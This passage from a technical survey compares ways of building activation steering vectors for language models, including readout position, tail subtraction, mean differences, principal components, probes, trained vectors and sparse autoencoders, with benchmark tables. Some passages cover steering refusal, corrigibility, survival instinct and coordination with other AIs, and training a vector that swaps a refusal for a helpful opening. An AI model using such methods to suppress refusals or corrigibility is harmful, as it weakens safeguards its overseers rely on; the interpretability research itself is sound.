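| Answer only | Last token | 0.625 | 0.257 | 0.314 | 0.789 | 0.496 |
| Answer only | Mean | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.185 | 0.670 | 0.324 |

With this calculation, the mean over prompt and answer scores slightly higher than the last prompt token. The last prompt token leads overall on Gemma because of two other calculations, the plain principal component (0.430 against 0.102) and the sparse autoencoder (0.702 against 0.532). The best readout also changes with the behaviour. Refusal scores are close to zero in two of the rows where nonsense scores are very high. Refusal and nonsense are single targets with 80 and 70 questions, so small differences in those columns mean little, but a fall from 0.537 to 0.037 is large.

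### Before the behaviour and after it

Ye and colleagues explain their results by when the readout happens relative to the behaviour. Let $p$ be a text that stops just before the behaviour, and $a_{1:k}$ the first $k$ tokens of a continuation, by which point the behaviour has appeared. They distinguish

$$b_\ell = h_{\ell,|p|}(p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\ell,k} = h_{\ell,|p|+k}(p \oplus a_{1:k})$$

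where $\oplus$ joins the two texts. They call $b_\ell$ an execution-boundary state, because the model is about to produce the behaviour, and $r_{\ell,k}$ a post-realization state. Their claim is that boundary activations make better steering vectors. After a model has written about dogs, its activations contain a record of this, which a classifier could detect. But the record need not be what makes a model write about dogs in the first place.

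To test this, they wrote prompts that stop just before the target behavior would appear. One tells the model to answer with a short sentence about dogs, asks what makes mornings easier, and ends partway through the assistant's reply, at "Mornings feel easier when I see my". A second version replaces the instruction with three complete examples, and a third includes both the instruction and the examples. Reading the last token of the third version gave success rates of 0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma, better than any row of the first table. Averaging over the tokens of the same texts gave 0.298, 0.527 and 0.551. This comparison is the cleanest evidence for reading the last token, since only the readout changed. The examples without the instruction did much worse, with last-token scores between 0.160 and 0.281.

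The dog result may have a more mundane explanation. At "when I see my", the activation must already favour "dog" as the next word, and a vector made from it may mostly raise the probability of that word. This would be enough for the vectors to succeed on the eleven things to mention. It would not explain the refusal vector as easily, because that prompt ends before the assistant has written anything.

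In style and persona tasks, it is hard to separate the model's state before it shows a behaviour from its state afterwards. Halfway through a cheerful sentence, the model has already shown the behaviour but is also preparing to continue it. Ye and colleagues call averages over such text mixed states, and think this is why answers sometimes make good source text. To get a cleaner separation, they used 16 tasks, with 958 pairs in total, in which the model completes a relation, such as a word and its opposite, a country and its capital, or a verb and its past tense. In these tasks, the behaviour is complete once the model has given its answer, such as "small" for "big". Scoring compares the output with the correct answer, so it needs no judge.

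Vectors from all three kinds of boundary prompt steered far better than vectors from texts that already contained the answer, which had a small effect. The boundary prompts included an instruction, examples or both, and Ye and colleagues read the activations at the last token. The texts with answers contained only the pair, such as "big" and "small", and Ye and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole text. Some of the gap could therefore come from the missing instruction or the averaging, rather than from the timing.

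Their next experiment goes back to the first 20 targets and removes a boundary direction $u$ from vectors that came from text with answers:

$$v_{\text{ablated}} = v - \frac{v^{\top}u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u$$

What remains of $v$ is perpendicular to $u$. If the original vectors worked because they contained a boundary component, removing it should weaken them.

| Source of the vector | Model | Before | After |
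|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, mean | Gemma | 0.521 | 0.305 |
| Prompt and answer, mean | Llama | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| Prompt and answer, mean | Qwen | 0.527 | 0.334 |
| Answer only, mean | Gemma | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| Answer only, mean | Llama | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| Answer only, mean | Qwen | 0.193 | 0.123 |

The vectors got weaker by between a quarter and two fifths, so they share something with the boundary directions. But any two vectors that make a model cheerful probably share a component, and removing it from either vector would weaken that vector, whichever token position it was read from. More than half of the effect also survived in every row.

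The results for Gemma also fit the theory awkwardly. The last token of a finished answer is the clearest case of "after", yet with the mean difference it gave the best score of any source for things to mention (0.847) and for nonsense (0.971). Perhaps the model stays ready to continue because the instruction is still in the context. The same readout averaged only 0.060 on Llama, so although timing clearly matters, it isn't the only factor.

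### Tail subtraction

A boundary activation also contains a lot of information unrelated to the target. After "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", any model will predict a noun, whether or not the earlier text mentions dogs. Ye and colleagues measured how much of the activation this accounts for by running the final question and half-finished reply without the instruction or examples. The cosine similarity between the activations with and without them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, was 0.82 on Qwen, 0.77 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama.

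Their remedy, tail subtraction, is to subtract the second activation from the first for every prompt $i$:

$$\tilde{s}^{(i)}_\ell = s^{(i)}_{\ell,\text{full}} - s^{(i)}_{\ell,\text{tail}}$$

The steering vector is the average of these differences or their principal component. The table compares this approach with using only the positive examples and with subtracting ordinary negative examples.

| Calculation | Model | Positive only | Minus negatives | Minus tails |
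|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Mean | Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Mean | Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Principal component | Gemma | 0.613 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Principal component | Llama | 0.226 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Principal component | Qwen | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

Tail subtraction gives the best result in every row, often by a lot. It makes a better contrast pair because the full prompt and the tail end with exactly the same words. The ordinary negative examples had the same layout as the positive ones but different instructions, examples and half-finished replies, so their last words differed. However, the full prompt always contains an earlier conversation and the tail never does, and averaging can't remove this difference. Some of the vector may therefore represent the presence of an instruction rather than its content.

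In Ye and colleagues' results with the mean, tail subtraction improved on ordinary negatives by 0.198 on Llama but only 0.141 on Qwen. This contradicts their statement that the gain is largest on Gemma and Qwen, where the tails were most similar to the full prompts.

### How far to trust the scores

All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The scores are also the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a user who had to fix these settings in advance would usually get lower scores. However, when Ye and colleagues repeated the main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions, the last prompt token still did better than the answer-only mean.

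The choice of judge has a larger effect on the numbers. The original judge matched independent labels on 87 per cent of 400 sampled answers, but when Gemma-3-27B scored the same outputs, the score for the answer-only mean on Llama rose from 0.119 to 0.589, and the score for the last prompt token rose from 0.336 to 0.797. The order stayed the same, but the ratio between the two scores fell from almost three to one to about four to three. The ranking of the best and worst sources is therefore much more trustworthy than any estimate of how many times better one is than the other.

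### Where averaging does better

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's persona vectors paper reached a different conclusion from theirs about the effect of source text, and add that it covered only a small set of traits. Anthropic takes its vectors from responses that show the trait, which looks like the method that ranked last in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

In Ye and colleagues' answer-only condition, the model processes the answer with nothing before it. A persona vector comes from a response that follows an instruction and a question, so it can carry traces of both. Ye and colleagues' comparison does not include an average over the response alone with the prompt still in context. The closest condition is the mean over prompt and answer together, which was best or joint best for persona and style targets on Gemma with four of the five calculations. The two sets of results may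 therefore hardly conflict on the traits that Anthropic studied.

Averaging over response tokens seems to suit traits like flattery, which continue from one sentence to the next, because the average keeps what the tokens have in common. A refusal, by contrast, is mostly decided by its first few words. Anthropic found that the persona vector is active before the response begins and that its activation predicts which persona the model will show. So the direction extracted from the responses overlaps with something already present at the end of the prompt.

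The case for averaging is stronger in multilingual work. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They added a vector for the difference between the two languages to try to make the English examples more useful. On mathematics problems in twelve languages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 61.0 per cent correctly without steering and 65.9 per cent with a vector averaged over all tokens of the extraction texts. A vector from the last token lowered accuracy to 59.9 per cent, below the 62.4 per cent reached with random vectors of matching length.

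The mean was better in eleven languages and tied in Japanese. The gap averaged about five questions out of 84 per language, but its exact size is uncertain because the comparison covers one model and one task.

Kirtane and Huang suggest that information about language is spread across the whole text, while the last token is easily affected by incidental details of position and punctuation. The last token is also a poor place to look for the language difference because of their setup. The extraction texts pair English and foreign-language questions, but the worked solutions are always in English, so texts that end with a solution end in much the same way whichever language the question was in.

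The vectors also serve different purposes. Ye and colleagues add theirs only while the model is generating, to change what it does next. Kirtane and Huang get their best average result by adding the vector to the English examples already in the prompt. They want to change how the model represents existing text, so an average over existing text is a natural source for the vector. A sensible first guess is to read at positions similar to those where the vector will be applied. This suggests reading at the end of the prompt for a choice the model makes at the start of its answer, and averaging over positions for a property that persists through the text.

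### A position for each layer

The readouts described so far use the same positions at every layer. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, let the position change from layer to layer. They used 512 concepts in five classes: fears, people who love a particular place, personas, experts and moods. For each concept, they prompted the model for an opinion on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half of the prompts began with a prefix, for instance an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

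They considered the four template tokens at the end of the prompt, which open the assistant's turn. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 32 layers, this already allows $4^{32}$ combinations, far too many to test. They therefore select the token that pays the most attention to the prefix. If $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x)$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $j$ at layer $\ell$ in prompt $x$, the choice from the four candidates $\mathcal{T}$ is

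$$t_\ell = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\max}\; \max_{x} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(x)$$

The idea is that the prefix introduces the concept, so a token that draws heavily on the prefix should hold more of the concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts that were steered successfully with each choice.

| Token read | Fears | Lovers of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
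|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker opening the header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker closing the header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Moving the readout by two tokens lowers the success rate for fears from 74.5 to 10.3 per cent, even though all four tokens come after the complete prompt and attention could bring the same information to each. Someone who tried only the closing marker, as in earlier work on this benchmark, would conclude that most fears can't be steered.

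Picking the best single token for each concept class would average 73.5 per cent, so most of the improvement over any one fixed token comes from adapting the token to the class. Changing the position between layers seems to help mainly with experts. But finding the best fixed token takes a full round of steering experiments for each candidate, and the attention rule needs none. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix, but this worked less well.

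They report steering about 95 per cent of the concepts with their complete method, but that figure also depends on grading each training example by its attention to the prefix instead of labelling it positive or negative. The rule needs a prefix to measure attention to, and it was used only to choose among template tokens, so the results don't show whether to average over a response.

### Reading attention heads

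A readout can also come from part of the model's computation instead of the whole residual stream. The attention step in each layer has several heads, each with its own attention pattern, that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) read these outputs one head at a time, aiming to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

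Inference-Time Intervention joins each question to a true or false answer, which gives 5,918 texts, and records every attention head's output at the last token. It trains a linear probe on each head's outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Many of these probes did no better than chance. The best, on a head in the fourteenth layer, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy, nearly as high as the 84.4 per cent reached by a probe on all the heads together.

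Li and colleagues steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. In each layer the intervention is

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h} Q_\ell^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\right)$$

where $P_\ell^h$ maps the residual stream into the smaller space of head $h$ and $Q_\ell^h$ maps the result back. The direction for that head is $\theta_\ell^h$, which is zero for heads they left alone, and $\sigma_\ell^h$ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it. Since $Q_\ell^h$ is linear, the additions in a layer amount to one fixed vector, $\alpha\sum_h Q_\ell^h \sigma_\ell^h \theta_\ell^h$, added to the residual stream. The method is still ordinary steering, with a vector assembled from selected heads.

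Their main score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to comment. The score rose from 30.5 per cent to 42.3 per cent when they steered the selected heads and to 35.4 per cent when they steered every head. Random directions gave 31.2 per cent. Leaving out the uninformative heads raised the best steering strength from 5 to 20. The later experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Davarmanesh and colleagues read the residual stream, which avoids training a probe for every head.

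Li and colleagues read activations at the end of a finished answer and still got a clear improvement, although the vector should be weak there under the boundary account. Truth may be a special case, because whether a statement is true often depends on its last few words. At the end of the question, the model has not yet made a claim, and the activations for a pair built from the same question would be identical.

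## Turning activations into a direction

After the readout, each example is a single list of numbers, and the next step turns a few hundred of these lists into one direction. The mean difference, the principal component and the linear probe use only the activations, but they can give very different directions on the same data. Two other methods take more computation and use additional information. Gradient descent adjusts a vector based on the steered model's output, and a sparse autoencoder supplies directions learned from a large body of general text.

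### The mean difference

The mean difference is $\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$, where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average positive and negative activations. It has no settings to tune, and its length is meaningful because adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical argument for it. Suppose the goal is one vector that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared miss is

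$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L$ is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}(h^{+} - h^{-})$, which is zero only when $v$ is the mean difference. Since $L$ is convex, that point is the minimum.

The proof is correct, but it holds for any two paired sets of numbers and doesn't involve behaviour. It applies to steering only if activations near those of the positive examples make the model behave as it does in those examples. Even then, the "optimal" vector includes any unwanted difference that all the pairs share.

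### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to contrast pairs, it starts from the difference $d_i$ within each pair and subtracts the average difference $\bar d$ from all of them, a step called centring. It then computes the covariance matrix $C$ and takes the direction with the largest variance:

$$d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(d_i - \bar d)(d_i - \bar d)^{\top}, \qquad v_{\text{PC}} = \underset{\lVert u\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; u^{\top} C u$$

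The result always has length one, so its length doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. Its sign is also arbitrary, because the activations have the same variance along $u$ and $-u$, so someone has to check which of the two points toward the behaviour.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the behaviour changes only the first, and four pairs have the differences (1.5, 2), (0.5, 2), (0.5, −2) and (1.5, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which is the behaviour's direction. But the first numbers have a variance of 0.25, the second numbers have a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated, so the principal component is (0, 1), and adding any multiple of it to an activation leaves the first number unchanged.

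Centring makes this failure more likely. Without it, the analysis would use

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = C + \bar d\,\bar d^{\top}$$

and the last term favours the direction of the mean difference. Suppose the second numbers in the example are ±0.8 instead of ±2, which gives them a variance of 0.64. Without centring, the first axis scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and wins. With centring it scores 0.25 and loses, because the subtraction has removed the signal the experimenter was looking for. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, which is the ideal case for steering, centring would leave only zeros, and Im and Li point out that the component would then be undefined.

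Zou and colleagues avoid this for functions such as honesty by reversing the sign of every other difference before the analysis. The average is then close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. The reversal doesn't affect the rest of the calculation, because $(-d_i)(-d_i)^{\top} = d_i d_i^{\top}$. In the ±0.8 example, reversing the first and third differences gives (−1.5, −0.8), (0.5, 0.8), (−0.5, 0.8) and (1.5, −0.8). These average exactly zero, and their principal component is (1, 0). In the ±2 example, the principal component still lies along the second axis, where the variance is 4, compared with 1.25 along the first.

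For concepts such as happiness, Zou and colleagues' appendix describes a procedure that finds the direction without labels. They divide the texts into random pairs, typically 5 to 128, subtract one text's activation from the other's, rescale each difference to length one and take the first principal component. Neither text in a pair is marked as the positive one, so the differences point both ways and roughly average out. They use labels only at the end, to fix the sign. They add that pairs whose texts differ more in the concept tend to give more consistent results.

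Users of steering software may not realise that it centres the data. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post about an open-source steering library, describes an attempt to make a vector for oceans by pairing one fixed prompt about oceans with a list of baseline words. Every difference then contains the same positive activation, which centring removes, leaving only the variation among the baseline words. The library's vector matched the principal component of the baseline words alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 (ignoring sign) at every layer. When the library computed vectors from two halves of the data, their similarity was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. This is one user's report, but the main result follows from the algebra. The post also reports that the library's PCA routine used random numbers without a fixed seed, so for weak concepts, two runs on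 identical data could produce vectors with a similarity as low as 0.52.

The principal component is worth using when there are no labels. With labelled pairs, using it assumes that the behaviour is the largest source of variation, which is more likely when the pairs are closely matched. For example, in Ye and colleagues' tail-subtraction experiment, the component tied with the mean on Gemma and beat it on Llama and Qwen.

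### Linear probes

A linear probe learns to tell positive activations from negative ones. In logistic regression, the most common kind, the probability that an activation is positive is

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the correct labels get high probabilities:

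$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \sigma(w^{\top}h_i^{+}+b) + \log\left(1-\sigma(w^{\top}h_i^{-}+b)\right)\right]$$

The steering vector is $w$. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

so the probe starts out as a mean difference. After that, each example counts in proportion to the probability that the probe still gives to the wrong label. Easy examples fade out, and the hard ones near the boundary increasingly decide the direction.

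Linear discriminant analysis reaches a similar kind of answer in one step. It assumes that both classes spread around their averages in the same way, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$v_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0), so that the behaviour again affects only the first number, and within each class the two numbers tend to rise and fall together:

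$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rescaled to length one, the discriminant is (0.78, −0.62), about 39 degrees from the mean difference. An activation's second number doesn't indicate the behaviour by itself, but we can use it to estimate how much of the first number is noise. If both numbers are high, the cause is probably the shared variation. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes most of that variation and makes the classes easier to tell apart. For normally distributed classes of equal size, the discriminant classifies about 80 per cent of activations correctly, compared with about 69 per cent for the mean difference.

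The same tilt is a drawback for steering. Steering along the discriminant far enough to raise the first number by 1 also lowers the second by 0.8, even though the second number is no lower in the positive examples than in the negative ones. The resulting combination is rare in both classes, and later layers may respond to it in unexpected ways.

Multiplying $v_{\text{LDA}}$ by $\Sigma$ removes the tilt and recovers the mean difference. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, includes a similar method that computes the signal's pattern instead of using the probe's weights.

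Another problem with the discriminant is that the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse when each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only a few hundred examples. The usual fix is to add a constant to its diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the mean difference.

A probe's weights don't have a natural length either, so *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rescales the logistic-regression direction to make its length equal the distance between the class averages along it. In the example above, that distance is 0.78, so the vector becomes (0.61, −0.49), with the same tilt as before.

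A further variant starts from a predictor that can be nonlinear. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the recursive feature machine, which trains a kernel regression $f$ to predict the label, then averages the outer products of its gradients:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

The procedure repeats, and the steering vector is the principal eigenvector of $M$ for the best predictor. Small changes to the activation along this direction affect the prediction most. Because the direction comes from a predictor, it could, like the probe's direction, reflect whatever helps classification.

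### A comparison at layer 13

Im and Li tested the calculations on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions like those of Panickssery and colleagues. They always read from and steered the residual stream at layer 13. For each vector, they used a validation set to choose a strength between 0.5 and 3, then measured accuracy on held-out questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer labelled positive. That percentage should be high when they add the vector and low when they subtract it.

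| Behaviour | Mean, added | Component, added | Probe, added | Mean, subtracted | Component, subtracted | Probe, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 | 16 | 48 | 34 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 | 24 | 40 | 28 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 | 20 | 64 | 48 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 16 |
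| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 | 18 | 30 | 26 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 | 28 | 48 | 30 |

The mean difference performs best in every row, whether added or subtracted. Adding or subtracting the component vector for refusal gives the same 64 per cent, so this vector has no measurable control over refusal.

Still, the comparison depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Im and Li's plot for corrigibility shows that the probe and the mean difference point in similar directions, but the probe's vector is much shorter. With strengths capped at 3, its steering may have been too weak. The component has a worse problem, since the positive and negative examples are separated along a direction almost perpendicular to it, and extra strength can't fix that. But Im and Li's formula for the component takes every difference in the same order, without the alternating signs that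 Zou and colleagues use. If their code follows the formula, part of the component's poor performance comes from the centring problem rather than from the original method.

The probe did better when the model wrote free answers. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate each answer for the behaviour, then measured the gap between the ratings with the vector added and with it subtracted. The probe had the largest gap on three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, where its gap was 7.58 points against 2.28 for the mean difference. The mean difference had the largest gap on the other four, but its lead on refusal means little, because it scored 10 when added and 9.6 when subtracted, so the answers looked like refusals either way. The component vectors scored about 4.5 on refusal both when added and when subtracted.

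A second analysis covered only the multiple-choice questions that the model already answered in the desired way. Adding the mean difference lowered the average probability of the desired answer for every behaviour, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct, while the probe raised it slightly. This makes sense because the mean difference is designed to move negative activations to where the positive ones are, so it pushes an activation that is already there too far. The corrigibility figure is hard to reconcile with an overall average probability of 86 per cent. If both used the same strength, at most about a third of the test questions can have been in this group.

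*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice of calculation matters less than this. It compared mean-difference vectors with principal components for several traits and found that their effects on behaviour never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment on Llama, the effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, even though the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. However, two vectors that barely change behaviour would also have similar effects, so the result is informative only where both clearly steer the model.

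### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these calculations. It covers 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept, half of which express the concept. In the detection test, a new passage's score is how strongly its activations point along the vector. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

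In the steering test, the model responds to ten general instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge model gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. They use half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to compute the final score.

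| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained on target responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of random pair differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
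| Principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe and the mean difference are equally good at detection, but the probe's steering score is less than half that of the mean difference. Vector length is a less likely explanation here than in Im and Li's experiment, because Wu and colleagues rescaled both vectors to length one and matched each vector's steering strength to the largest activations along it. The tilt in the worked example fits the result well.

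Good detection is a weak sign of good steering. A classifier that only counted the words in the passage, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914 on detection. Many of these concepts evidently have their own vocabulary, so a vector can detect them well just by tracking those words.

The training data may also have made the contrast-based vectors less effective. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, while the Gemma model itself wrote the negative ones in response to unrelated instructions. Each mean difference may therefore include a direction from Gemma's style to GPT-4o-mini's.

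*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a smaller test from 2023, had already found the same split between classifying and steering. It ran Llama 2 on pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant event than the other. Logistic regression was the best classifier, with about 83 per cent accuracy, but it steered clearly worse than the other methods in later layers, even though all the vectors at a given layer had the same length. The researchers then removed each direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the mean difference greatly reduced the new classifier's accuracy, but removing the probe's direction barely changed it. So the probe's direction captured only one of many usable cues about pleasantness. The researchers suspect that the probe relied on correlations that help to classify the examples but have no effect on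 later layers.

A probe is therefore worth training to monitor activations, though the mean difference did this just as well on AxBench. For steering, a probe takes more work than the mean difference and usually gives a worse vector.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

The calculations above hope that a difference between activations will also change the output. Training a vector tests the output directly. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, the model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent looks for the vector that makes the response most likely:

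$$\max_v \;\sum_{t} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + v\right)$$

This method extends Subramani and colleagues' approach from single sentences to many responses that share a behaviour. It takes more compute than a mean difference, because each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

The simple version of this came last on AxBench, with a score of 0.026. The best steering vector there, ReFT-r1, was also trained, so the details of training evidently matter. Wu and colleagues train ReFT-r1 to detect and steer with the same direction $w$. During training, the steering strength is the average of the $k$ highest projections of the text's tokens onto $w$. The loss rewards making the target responses more likely and penalises projections on the remaining tokens. ReFT-r1 was competitive with prompting on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one it scored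 0.630 at the better layer, compared with 1.075 for prompting.

One weakness of the simple version is its fixed strength. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, report that vectors trained at a strength of 1 steer badly, and that the usual remedy is to search for a good strength afterwards, which takes hundreds of sampled responses for every vector. They train the strength $\alpha$ together with the direction $v$ instead. The push is $\alpha v$, and one training step changes it by

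$$\Delta(\alpha v) = (\Delta\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

They want each of these terms to stay about the same size however many numbers $n$ an activation has. If one term shrank as models got wider, training would change only the strength or only the direction, and if one grew, training would become unstable. Their analysis shows that the two learning rates must be inversely proportional to each other. In practice, they make the learning rate and starting size of the direction's entries proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and those of the strength proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for activations of 4,096 numbers.

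The remaining constants need tuning once for each layer of a model, and every later vector can reuse them. The tuning is therefore worth the effort for someone who needs hundreds of vectors, but not for someone who needs only one. Bao and colleagues found that the vectors they trained this way did better on AxBench when applied to only a few prompt tokens than when applied to the whole sequence, a result they describe as counterintuitive.

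Training can also work from one example. The experimenter takes one prompt and trains a vector to raise the probability of a chosen response, to lower the probability of the response the model would normally give, or both:

$$\max_v \; \log P_v(y^{\text{wanted}} \mid x) + \log\left(1 - P_v(y^{\text{unwanted}} \mid x)\right)$$

where $P_v$ is the probability with the vector added. For a refusal, the wanted response might be the opening of a helpful answer, and the unwanted one an apology. Some vectors made this way change the model's behaviour on many other prompts. This is surprising given how badly mean differences from a single pair tend to do, but the two methods learn different things from an example. Subtraction keeps everything that differs between two texts, while the gradient favours changes that affect the output.

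Vectors trained on different single prompts vary a lot, and many transfer poorly, because optimizing on one prompt can find a peculiar way of producing one particular string. It is therefore sensible to train several vectors on different prompts and compare them on separate examples. The vector's length also needs a limit, because the objective doesn't prevent it from growing until it overwhelms the original activation.

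One-example training is most useful when contrast pairs are impossible to collect. A model might behave well on every known input and badly on a few unknown ones, which leaves no examples of the bad behaviour to average. The experimenter can still write an example of that behaviour and train a vector to produce it. Success shows that a vector can produce the output, but not that the model already tended to produce it, because the optimiser may have found a direction the model never uses on its own.

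### Vectors from sparse autoencoders

Hiramatsu and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on differences between activations, but most sparse autoencoders learn from the activations themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write such a network in two steps, with the activation $x$ as a row of numbers:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

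The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list $z$, with one number for each feature. Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets small values to zero, so most features are off for any given token. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ by adding up its rows, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for. The hope is that a short description will use meaningful parts, such as one feature for baseball and another for apologies.

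To steer with feature $f$, the simplest way is to add its decoder row $w_f$ like any other steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen instead fix the feature's value at $\alpha$, rebuild the activation and put back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. Everything except feature $f$ cancels, leaving

$$x \leftarrow x + (\alpha - z_f)\,w_f$$

This is additive steering with a strength that shrinks when the feature is already active. It should reduce the overshoot Im and Li found on questions the model already answered in the desired way.

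The encoder and decoder can have different directions for the same feature, for the same reason that a probe differs from a mean difference. The encoder has to detect the feature among others that overlap with it. Steering uses the decoder direction because it describes what the feature adds to an activation.

The main difficulty is finding the right feature. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues first chose features whose automatically generated labels matched the concepts. These scored 0.165 for steering, below the mean difference. Choosing the features that best detected each concept in the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

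*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers an explanation. Most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. After filtering for features that strongly affect the output, the paper found that autoencoders scored highest at layer 31 of the larger Gemma among methods that work on internal activations, and reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score at layer 20. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

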